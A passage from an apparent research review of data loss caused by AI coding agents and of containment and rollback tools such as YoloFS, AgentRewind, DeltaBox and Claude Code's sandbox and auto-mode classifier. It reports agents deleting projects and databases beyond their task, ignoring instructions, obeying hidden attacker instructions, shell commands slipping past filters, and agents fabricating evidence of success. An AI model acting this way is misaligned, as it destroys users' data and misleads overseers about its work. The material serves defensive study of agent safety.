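Among the 180 reports where recoverability is known, recovery was easy in 31% and took considerable effort in 29%. In the other 40%, some or all of the data was permanently lost. If all 27 users whose outcome is unknown had recovered everything, the share with permanent loss would still be about 35%. The bias of public complaints towards serious harm matters more than these missing cases. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded data loss in 170 of their 547 incidents (31%), but this is only partly independent support, since both collections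 draw heavily on GitHub issues about coding agents and probably share some incidents.

The researchers also labelled the causes in all 290 reports. Many reports have several, so the counts overlap:

| Source | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | took an action the user did not intend | 130 |
| | did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| | followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 |
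| Harness (218) | had a guardrail that failed | 147 |
| | had a fixed policy that was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User (105) | approved actions in advance | 80 |
| | approved a command without being able to tell its effect | 31 |

In most of the unintended actions, the agent pursued the wrong goal or went too far. One user asked an agent to reorganise a folder and archive whatever it couldn't sort, and it deleted years of teaching materials. Another agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. In 28 of the 56 reports of broken instructions, the harness had dropped the instruction from the context when it compacted a long session, so even a better model couldn't have followed it.

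The harness's count being the highest doesn't mean the harness is the most to blame, because a mistake by the model can also count against the harness if a guardrail should have stopped it. The 83 weaknesses also include faults that don't involve a model's mistake, such as a sandbox that fails to start.

### Why filters and sandboxes fail

The shell tool is exempt from the policies on built-in tools, and this exemption contributed to 77 reports. Agents can hardly avoid the shell, because harnesses often lack built-in tools for basic jobs such as moving or renaming a file. Zhong and colleagues attribute 65% of all damage in their reports to shell commands.

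Filters are supposed to close the gap, but they check only a command's wording. They miss some harmful commands, and they can allow a normally harmless command even when the agent adds an unusual option that makes it overwrite files. Sometimes the command only names a script, whose contents the filter never examines. Filters failed in these ways in 52 reports.

Someone has to set a sandbox's boundary before the work begins. In the 41 reports that involve sandboxes, the boundary was often too tight for legitimate work and too loose to prevent harm. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some users turned the sandbox off altogether after repeated offers to rerun failed commands without it. Inside the boundary, agents could still delete project files and read any credentials the sandbox exposed.

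Fixed policies create the same pressure. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Approval prompts are a poor substitute because they show the command but not the files it will change, and a long session can produce hundreds of prompts.

Zhong and colleagues trace these failures to an information gap, where neither the user nor the agent can reliably tell what a command does to files, and a control gap, where neither can reliably prevent or undo a harmful effect.

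Existing tools for undoing changes close only part of the control gap. Git covers the files a user has chosen to track in one repository and keeps their history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot can reverse edits made with their built-in tools but not changes made through the shell. Wang and Zheng (2026) make the same criticism of Claude Code's snapshots, which miss the files a shell command adds when it installs a software package.

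*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) gives more recent evidence of the information gap. It reconstructs 30 episodes from GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, the control the user relied on existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user had put safety rules in a subfolder, as Claude Code's documentation allows. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one tool. The agent edited files through the shell instead, and a corrupted file reached version control and the backups before anyone noticed.

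In 16 of Yan's episodes, the user noticed the problem only after the damage was done. Yan selected well-documented cases, so these counts don't show how often such problems occur. At least one of the cases also seems to be among the 290 reports. In that case, a Gemini CLI agent deleted a Git branch even though the user had written rules against it and the program listed those rules as active.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

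YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real filesystem. Each command can access the disk only through YoloFS, so it can't bypass YoloFS to change the real files, however the agent writes it.

Suppose a command in the online shop's codebase edits `pricing.py`, deletes `notes.txt` and renames `invoices.py` to `billing.py`. When the command opens `pricing.py` for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the command edits the copy. YoloFS marks `notes.txt` as absent but leaves the real file in place. For the renamed file, it records that `billing.py` refers to the contents of the real `invoices.py`, without copying them.

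YoloFS stores these three facts in memory, in a map from file names to their current contents. Later commands use the map, so they find the files as if the changes had taken place. The agent can run the tests on the new `pricing.py` while the real file remains unchanged.

YoloFS also writes every change to a journal. At the end of the session, a separate program reads the journal and shows the user the net result: one file modified, one deleted and one renamed. The user can commit the changes to the real files, abort to discard them, or leave them held and decide later. The agent cannot commit or abort.

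### Snapshots the agent can return to

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command. It shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot to undo a mistake. For example, if the edit to `pricing.py` is correct but a later cleanup command deletes the whole test folder, the agent can restore the folder and keep the edit. Aborting the session would discard the edit too.

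To take a snapshot, YoloFS writes a marker in the journal and raises a counter by one. It records the counter's current value with each copy it makes in the store. If a command writes to a copy made before the latest snapshot, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, it replays the relevant part of the journal to rebuild the map as it was then, and switches to that map. Ordinary reads and writes use only the current map, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

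Returning to a snapshot adds another marker to the journal and erases nothing. If the agent undoes the cleanup and then finds that the project no longer needed those tests, it can go back to the state after the deletion. The user can also inspect the abandoned changes. Conventional rollback, as in the filesystem ZFS, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS protects Git's history as it does any other files, so its *Design and implementation* concludes that a user can recover even when an agent corrupts that history. Restoring the files does not restore the model's context, which still contains the failed attempt.

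### Access rules and a hostile build

If a program reads a password and sends it to an attacker, discarding the session won't undo the leak. YoloFS therefore checks each access against rules that the user sets for files and folders. A rule can allow everything, deny everything, allow only reads, prompt the user for every access, or prompt only for writes. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule covers an item.

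When a rule requires the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the program's name, the file and the operation. The user can answer for this one access or turn the answer into a rule. If no answer arrives in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The agent can't answer its own requests or change the rules. Because YoloFS asks during the task, users don't have to predict everything the task will need, and they can loosen or tighten a rule at any point. Landlock, the Linux mechanism behind the Codex and Cursor sandboxes, can tighten a running program's restrictions but can't loosen them.

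Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent building a program that uses a malicious software package. The agent starts the build without an approval prompt. A script in the package then tries to read the user's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other machines. The key is in the home folder, where YoloFS asks for permission by default, so the script pauses and the user sees which file it is trying to read. The user refuses, and the script can't read the key.

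Suppose the script also tries to replace a settings file that the terminal loads at startup, as in another of the paper's examples. This file is also in the home folder, so YoloFS asks again. If the user allows this by mistake, the real settings file still doesn't change, because YoloFS holds the new version for review. After the build, the agent receives a list that includes the refused read and the changed file. In the paper's account, the agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different package.

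### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents notice such things, the researchers built 11 tasks around routine commands that secretly did damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Three tasks used a single readable script, three hid the damage one step deeper, two hid it behind at least three steps, and three used compiled programs without their source code. The agents received no hint to look for damage.

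Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the other, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before continuing. With YoloFS and the same model, it noticed the damage and restored the files in eight tasks. After the formatter ran, Claude Code saw two deleted documents and two rewritten source files in the list of changes. It went back to the earlier snapshot, read the script and wrote, "CRITICAL: This is a destructive script, not a legitimate formatter!"

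In the remaining three tasks, Claude Code accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. An installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults for a production system, which the agent called "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In the third task, a tool that was supposed to repair settings files reset them instead. The real files were still intact in all three tasks, and a user could have rejected the changes.

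*Benchmark methodology and results*, a summary on YoloFS's website, scores this as 11 out of 11 for YoloFS at catching the damage and 0 out of 11 for Codex. The scoring favors YoloFS. It credits YoloFS for three tasks in which the agent left the damage for the user to find, but gives Codex no credit for asking the user in all 11 tasks before it ran the command outside its sandbox. This is partly justified, because YoloFS would show the user a list of deleted files while Codex showed only the command, but no person took part in either test.

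The comparison between Claude Code with and without YoloFS is the most informative, since the model was the same. Copilot, which also used Sonnet 4.6, did no better than plain Claude Code. Showing the agent the effects of its commands clearly helped in these tasks, but eleven tasks are too few to say how often it would help in general. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small to give agents a fair chance of spotting the danger beforehand, but this also kept the lists of changes short. Two missing documents would be much harder to notice after a build that creates thousands of files.

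### Routine tasks and speed

A second set of 112 tasks measured how often the user has to step in during harmless work. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project folder. A program played the user and chose to allow the access and not be asked again whenever the harness offered that option.

| Configuration | Questions to the user per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks passed |
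|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 1.1 | 99% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Codex | 0.4 | 1.8 | 100% |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 1.1 | 96% |
| Gemini | 2.2 | 2.9 | 75% |

Across all the tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's questions from roughly 100 to 45, none of them about files inside the project. The high pass rate also suggests that the list of changes rarely led the agent to undo something it should have kept, at least in tasks this simple. Codex asked equally few questions because it tried each command in its sandbox first, so it often ran the command twice.

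Permission decisions about files are also easier to reuse than decisions about commands. To replace one word in a file, Codex wrote a multi-line script with its own error checks. A rule allowing that exact script will probably never apply again, and a rule allowing all similar commands permits far too much. A YoloFS rule applies to the file, regardless of which command accesses it.

Plain Claude Code would probably ask fewer questions today than the 0.9 the researchers measured. They tested version 2.1.45, before Auto mode became the default for interactive sessions, and told every agent to use shell commands.

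YoloFS is nearly as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. Reading and writing a large file took within about 2% of the time it took on Ext4. In a longer test with the Linux source code, YoloFS was as fast as Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, which is included in Linux and also keeps changes in a separate layer, was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS, the research filesystem by Wang and Zheng, added more than two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds.

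### Remote systems, leaked secrets and careless users

YoloFS would not have saved the PocketOS database. The agent deleted it with a web request to Railway, and YoloFS controls only the files on the user's machine. The Replit and DataTalks.Club losses also happened in databases on remote servers. YoloFS might have interrupted the PocketOS agent earlier, when it read the access token, but only if a rule protected the file containing the token. By default, an agent can read files inside the project without asking for permission. The developer who allegedly lost 48,000 files on a Windows machine could not have used YoloFS there, because it runs only on Linux.

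Other designs for undoing an agent's work have the same difficulty with remote systems. Unlike YoloFS, *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves and restores an entire sandbox, including running programs as well as files, but it can't recall a message that has left the machine. *AgentRewind* (2026) rewinds the agent's context together with its files, and lists network requests and calls to outside services among the things it doesn't undo.

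*Cordon* (2026) treats local changes and external effects differently for this reason. It can roll back a local change, but it has to delay an external effect, record it, or compensate for it later with a new action that offsets it, such as refunding a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

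Secrets are hard to protect even on the user's own machine. A legitimate program may need the SSH key, for example to upload code to GitHub. If the user permanently allows access to the key, that rule applies to every program the agent runs, including a malicious package. Deciding on each access separately is safer, but then the user has to answer the repeated questions that a permanent rule avoids.

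YoloFS also depends on the user to refuse harmful actions. The simulated user in the 112 tasks allowed everything and would have given away the key in the build example. A user who committed every session without looking would have lost the source code in the deployment task. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had already stopped reviewing individual actions, and they may well stop reading the lists of changes too.

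A single list of changes at the end is easier to check than hundreds of commands, and a missing source folder stands out if the list is short. But the list won't show that an edit to `pricing.py` calculates the discount incorrectly, and the user expected that file to change. The evaluation had no human participants, so it didn't measure how carefully people read the lists. After the Linux test, the list would have had more than 100,000 entries.

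## Runs that go wrong early, and rewinding them: AgentRewind

With YoloFS, an agent can undo a command if the damage appears in the list of changed files, but many mistakes have no visible effect until much later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command to enter the repository's folder. The command printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked, but the agent was still outside the repository. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and got its first error at step 23, when Git returned "not a git repository".

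### When failed runs go wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues collected 3,843 trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 240 command-line tasks scored only on the final state of the system. The trajectories covered seven models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B) and three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2). The researchers kept 89 tasks so they could compare all 21 combinations on the same work. This left 1,794 trajectories, 1,184 of which had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

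The annotators marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the outcome; lock-in, after which the agent never got back on track; and the first visible sign of trouble. The runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median positions of the three points were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16. In the website run, the points came at steps 2, 6 and 23.

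There was usually less time to correct a run than these medians suggest. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, and the median gap between the two was one step. But 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

The researchers use "lock-in" to describe what agents did, and don't claim that recovery was impossible afterwards. At step 23, GPT-5 could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository. The early medians are therefore good evidence that agents seldom recover without help, but weaker evidence that they no longer could.

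In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause was a false premise, at 31%. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The reply, "sudo: not found", meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. A lack of knowledge or ability caused 33% of the failures, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest.

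Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one mistake. Error messages and other warning signs appeared about as often in failed runs as in successful ones. But agents acted on at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, and did so before lock-in in only 37% of the failed ones.

After lock-in, 82% of the failed runs continued without real progress. In 24% of failed runs, the agent detected a problem but kept trying to fix the wrong cause. This was the most wasteful pattern, accounting for 39% of the wasted steps. The agent fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. Getting stuck therefore seems to cause some false completion reports, and an agent that could get unstuck might make fewer of them.

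### The right code, edited wrongly

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) compared 16,758 trajectories with the project developers' own fixes. The runs used three harnesses (SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent) and seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models with 8 to 480 billion parameters. When the five stronger models failed on SWE-bench Verified, they had usually found the right code. In 60% to 69% of these failures with SWE-agent and OpenHands, the agent edited at least half of the functions that the developers had changed, but its patch was still wrong. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, their failures were more often due to not finding or reading the right code.

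The researchers then sorted 914 failures of this kind, all from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. They labelled 39.7% "coherence collapse", meaning the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or damaged its progress. The share ranged from 36% to 56% when they varied the thresholds of their sorting rule.

In 266 of the 914 failures, the agent tried at least three edits in the right file, and none survived in the final patch. In one task, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years. It edited the right part of the code twice, and the second edit undid the first. Two more edits failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer there. The agent then submitted a change to an unrelated file.

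In another 97 failures, the agent wrote something close to the correct fix and later spoiled it. This was about equally common in short and long runs, so a long context is unlikely to be the main reason. In five of these failures, the earlier edit was identical to the developers' fix apart from spacing. Kim and colleagues submitted those five edits to the benchmark, and all passed.

A harness that saved every edit that passed the tests would have rescued the five. But it would have to run the tests after each edit, which the researchers estimate could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. And when a user reports a new bug, there is often no test yet that exposes it.

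Other agents never finish a repair. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) examined 1,100 failed runs from an experiment with 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 386 of them (35.1%), the agent stalled, repeated ineffective actions or exhausted its budget. In another 32.9%, the agent finished a patch, but it was wrong or incomplete.

They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-4.7-Flash and Devstral-Small, each with six harnesses: OpenCode, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and Agentless. The failures varied greatly by combination, with loops and exhausted budgets accounting for 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in SWE-agent but only 32% in OpenHands. The 35.1% is a rough figure, because it depends on the limits set for each harness and because the two Claude models that labelled the runs agreed on only 71% of them. Zhao, Li and colleagues may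 have undercounted such failures, since they excluded runs that timed out or ended incomplete.

### How small risks add up

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the run. The probability that all *n* steps succeed is then

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable per step has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a failure. Its chance of success drops to one half after 69 steps. Raising reliability to 99.9% per step raises the chance of completing 100 steps to about 90%.

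*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, applies the same idea to entire tasks, measured by how long a person would need for them. If the risk of failure per minute of human work is constant, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

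Ord now thinks instead that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across different tasks can't establish this either. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant risk of 0.1% per step and the other half a constant risk of 3%. The average risk is 1.55% at the first step. After 100 steps, about 95% of the surviving runs are on the safer tasks, and the average risk has dropped to about 0.24%, even though no task became safer.

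The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how a model's own earlier errors affect it by inserting wrong answers into the history of a long, simple task and measuring accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made, and larger models were no less susceptible. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when a model reasons in writing before it answers, so newer models may largely avoid it.

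One false belief can also cause mistakes in many steps, as it did in the website run. If mistakes cluster like this, an agent that gets 99% of steps right on average will complete more than 37% of its 100-step runs without any mistake, but its bad runs will contain many. The decisive errors that Zhao, Li and colleagues found also came earlier than they would if every step carried the same risk. With a 1% risk at each step of a 27-step run, the median error would come at about step 13, but the observed median was step 7.

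The formula's least realistic assumption is that every mistake is fatal. If the agent completely repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the probability of success becomes

P(success) = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs half of its mistakes, a 100-step run succeeds 61% of the time. If it repairs 80% of them, the run succeeds 82% of the time. Better recovery can therefore help as much as making far fewer mistakes.

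### How AgentRewind returns to an earlier point

An agent that cannot return to an earlier point in its run has to repair everything a mistake has changed, including its own conclusions. *AgentRewind* lets the agent go back to such a point and restores its files and context as they were then.

At step *t*, the model has a context *c*ₜ, and the workspace, the folder the agent works in, has a state *s*ₜ. From the context, the model generates an output *u*ₜ. The harness carries it out, which changes the workspace to *s*ₜ₊₁ and produces a result *o*ₜ₊₁. It then adds *u*ₜ and *o*ₜ₊₁ to the context, which becomes *c*ₜ₊₁. AgentRewind saves the context and the workspace as a pair before each output:

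*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints with a summary of what the agent did after each and which files changed. With the other, the agent chooses a checkpoint *d*ₖ and writes a note *m* about what it has learned, such as which idea turned out to be wrong. AgentRewind adds the note to the set *M* of all notes so far, restores the old workspace, and inserts the notes into the old context:

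*M* ← *M* ∪ {*m*}
*s*′ = *s*ₖ
*c*′ = Inject(*c*ₖ, *M*)

The agent continues from there. AgentRewind reads the earlier outputs and results from its log, so it doesn't run the earlier commands again.

In one test, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and produce a catalogue of image files. Six files were deliberately damaged and had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent without rewinding recreated damaged files, but their contents differed from the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. Another agent started over 26 times, which restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and its last attempt met 8. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program. The repairs were still in place and the six files were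 intact. The agent also had a note warning about the setting, and it met all 10 requirements.

### Four strategies on MettleBench

The same team built MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the list in order and describes the first requirement that the work doesn't meet. The agent can then try again. A run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail on the same one.

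A task counts as solved only if the final state *s* passes every check *g*₁ to *g*ₙ:

Success(*s*) = 1 if *g*₁(*s*) = *g*₂(*s*) = … = *g*ₙ(*s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Progress measures how far the agent got down the list before the first failed check. If *ℓ* is the number of checks it passed up to that point, then

*ρ*(*s*) = *ℓ* / *n*

An agent that passes the first six of eight checks, fails the seventh and passes the eighth therefore has a progress score of 6/8, or 75%.

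The AgentRewind paper compares four strategies, using mini-SWE-agent as the harness. With "continue", the agent keeps working from the current state after a rejection. "Restart with experiences" resets everything but gives the agent a record of its earlier failures. "Safety review" works like "continue", except that a second model can block any tool call. The table gives averages over three runs.

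| Strategy | GPT-5.4: solved | GPT-5.4: progress | GPT-5.4 mini: solved | GPT-5.4 mini: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Restart with experiences | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 54.4% | 36.2% | 64.5% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

With GPT-5.4, restarting with a record of past failures achieved more than half of AgentRewind's gain over continuing the run. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind solved more tasks than restarting did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

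Safety review nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. The reviewer was AgentDoG, a model with about four billion parameters, and the harness also blocked a call if AgentDoG crashed or gave an unreadable answer. At least one of its refusals was justified, because the agent was about to rewrite a reference file it had been told to leave alone. But some tasks require actions that look dangerous, such as purging leaked passwords from a Git history, so AgentDoG probably blocked necessary work too. Those blocks don't explain why GPT-5.4 mini did about as well with the reviewer as without it. MettleBench scores also don't count harm prevented, so we can't tell from them whether the review made the agents safer.

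When GPT-5.4's context was rewound but its files were not, it solved 43.9% of the tasks. When it rewound without the notes, it solved 51.2%. Both results are worse than the 62.2% it solved without rewinding. An agent has a false picture of its workspace if its context is rewound but its files are not, and without notes it can easily repeat its mistake. Restoring the files but leaving the context alone did better than not rewinding, with 65.9% solved.

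In a more direct test of recovery, 50 runs in which "continue" had failed were each resumed twice from the same state, once with AgentRewind and once by continuing. AgentRewind rescued 15 runs and continuing rescued 4.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that the team did not design. AgentRewind solved 83.1% of them, compared with 78.7% for continuing, a difference of four tasks. Restarting solved 70.8%. MettleBench favours rewinding because many of its tasks include operations that are hard to reverse, although every task can be solved without going back.

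Both benchmarks also gave the agent feedback when its work was wrong, which a user's project often can't do. Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 watch for failures in unfinished runs, and it flagged at most 8.7% of them before lock-in. Rewinding makes early detection less important, because the agent can go back after lock-in, but it still needs some sign of the failure before the run ends. The agent must also go back far enough. In the website run, returning to step 3 would have kept the false belief from step 2.

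*HerAgent* (2026) makes that choice more systematic for one job, installing the software a project needs. It saves a checkpoint after each block of commands that passes a check. If a later block fails, it first tries to repair that block and goes further back only if the evidence points to an earlier block.

AgentRewind can restore the Git history of a repository in a subfolder, but not of one at the top of the workspace, where programmers usually keep it. If the agent rewrites that history and then rewinds, the files return to their earlier state but the history stays rewritten.

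### Restoring running programs, and the cost

AgentRewind doesn't restore running programs either. If a test server has loaded a settings file into memory, it will keep using the discarded settings after AgentRewind restores the file. DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, avoids this by restoring files and process memory together.

When DeltaBox saves a checkpoint, it makes the current layer of file changes read-only and starts a new layer on top. It also makes a frozen copy of the running process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. To restore the checkpoint, it switches back to the old layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, this restores the agent's context too. Files outside the task's repository stay as they are.

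DeltaBox takes a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model, and rolls back in 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, took 425 and 644 milliseconds to roll back and about a second to take a checkpoint. Rolling back by repeating all the earlier commands took 14 seconds.

This speed matters most when a program explores many alternative solutions and backtracks constantly. In those searches, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with existing systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. The faster system would make little difference for an agent that rewinds twice in an hour.

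*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) treats each command like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace. The sandbox blocks commands on a list of dangerous ones and runs harmless ones directly. It copies the workspace before running any other command, and restores the copy if the command exits with an error. In Yan's small test, the sandbox rolled back all 20 induced failures.

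Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Most of the extra time went into copying a 250-megabyte folder, so the delay would probably be longer for a larger project.

| System | What it restores | What triggers the return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | workspace files and the model's context | the agent's decision | the agent redoes the discarded steps |
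| DeltaBox | files in the task's repository and running programs | usually a search program | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore |
| Yan's sandbox | workspace files | a command that exits with an error | 1.82 s for a package installation |

The main weakness of Yan's sandbox is that it undoes a command only when the command ends in an error. It can clean up after an installation that breaks halfway, but a command that deletes the wrong folder usually finishes without an error. The sandbox then keeps the result and discards the copy that could have undone it.

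### When there is nothing to rewind

Like YoloFS, these three systems can't undo effects on remote systems, so the agent has to take compensating actions. In Yan's example, an agent starts a rented server and then fails a check. The system would have to restore the local files and also ask the provider to shut the server down.

Shutting down a new server is easy, though the provider may still charge for the time it ran. Deletion is much harder to compensate for. The PocketOS agent could have replaced the database volume it deleted, but the new volume would have been empty. Only Railway could restore the data, and only because it still had a copy. A deletion is reversible if the service provides a way to undo it, as Railway now does. The closest an agent can come to undoing an email is to send a correction, which may arrive after the recipient has acted on the first message.

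Rewinding the context can make the problem worse. If an agent charges a customer's card, gets stuck on a later step and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, the restored context contains no record of the charge. The agent may then charge the card again unless its note mentions the first payment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch between the context and the outside world as one of five ways a rollback can disrupt an agent's work.

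Dong and colleagues distinguish between requests that are safe to repeat, such as downloading a package, and those that change something on a remote system. The sandbox can't handle the second kind alone. The remote service can group several changes so it can cancel them together, or the harness can hold a request back until the agent has finished the steps that might fail. Holding a request back works only if the agent doesn't need the response to continue. For example, an agent that must create a cloud database before testing its code can't delay the request.

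## Approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic approval: Claude Code

When nobody can undo an action, the harness has to stop it before it runs. But a harness that asks for approval of every action gives the user little reason to use an agent. Anthropic has tried three ways of deciding which of Claude Code's actions may proceed without a person's approval. At first, Claude Code asked before nearly every change. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox where commands run without approval prompts. In March 2026, it added auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

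### Prompts that people stop reading

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that asking users for approval before acting seemed reasonable because most of them were developers, who could read a shell command and judge its risk. Approval fatigue set in within weeks. Users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and they approved about 93%. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

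A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. This comparison is also weak evidence, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through the session the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

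The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Low stakes could explain why so few refused, but not why the rate fell during a session, since the stakes stayed the same. The decline looks like fatigue, unless the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were hastier from the start.

By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off at least some approval prompts, either by using the mode that bypasses permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic thinks they had moved from checking each step to stepping in when something went wrong. That works only if they notice the problem before the damage is done,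 and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

### A sandbox in place of questions

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox with two limits. Commands can change files only in the working folder, and they can reach the internet only through a program outside the sandbox, which allows approved sites and prompts the user to approve new ones. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because, without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out a secret file, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

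In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The experiment suggests that they would still miss many dangerous commands, because testers approved about five in six even early in a session. The sandbox helps mainly because its limits apply whether or not anyone is paying attention.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, some users turned sandboxes off because of this kind of friction.

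Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on a remote server and keeps Git credentials out of it. The agent uploads code through a program outside the sandbox, which checks the destination before adding the real credential. Keeping powerful credentials from an agent prevents it from misusing them as the PocketOS agent did.

### A second model in the user's place

Auto mode, now the default, began as an option for some customers. It first applies the user's own rules, but sets aside any that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run. File reads and most edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review, on the reasoning that users can check edits through version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

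The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because these could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It doesn't receive tool results either, since these may contain hostile text. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier performed worse. When Anthropic included only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

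Because of this choice, when an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons in writing in the second stage before it decides.

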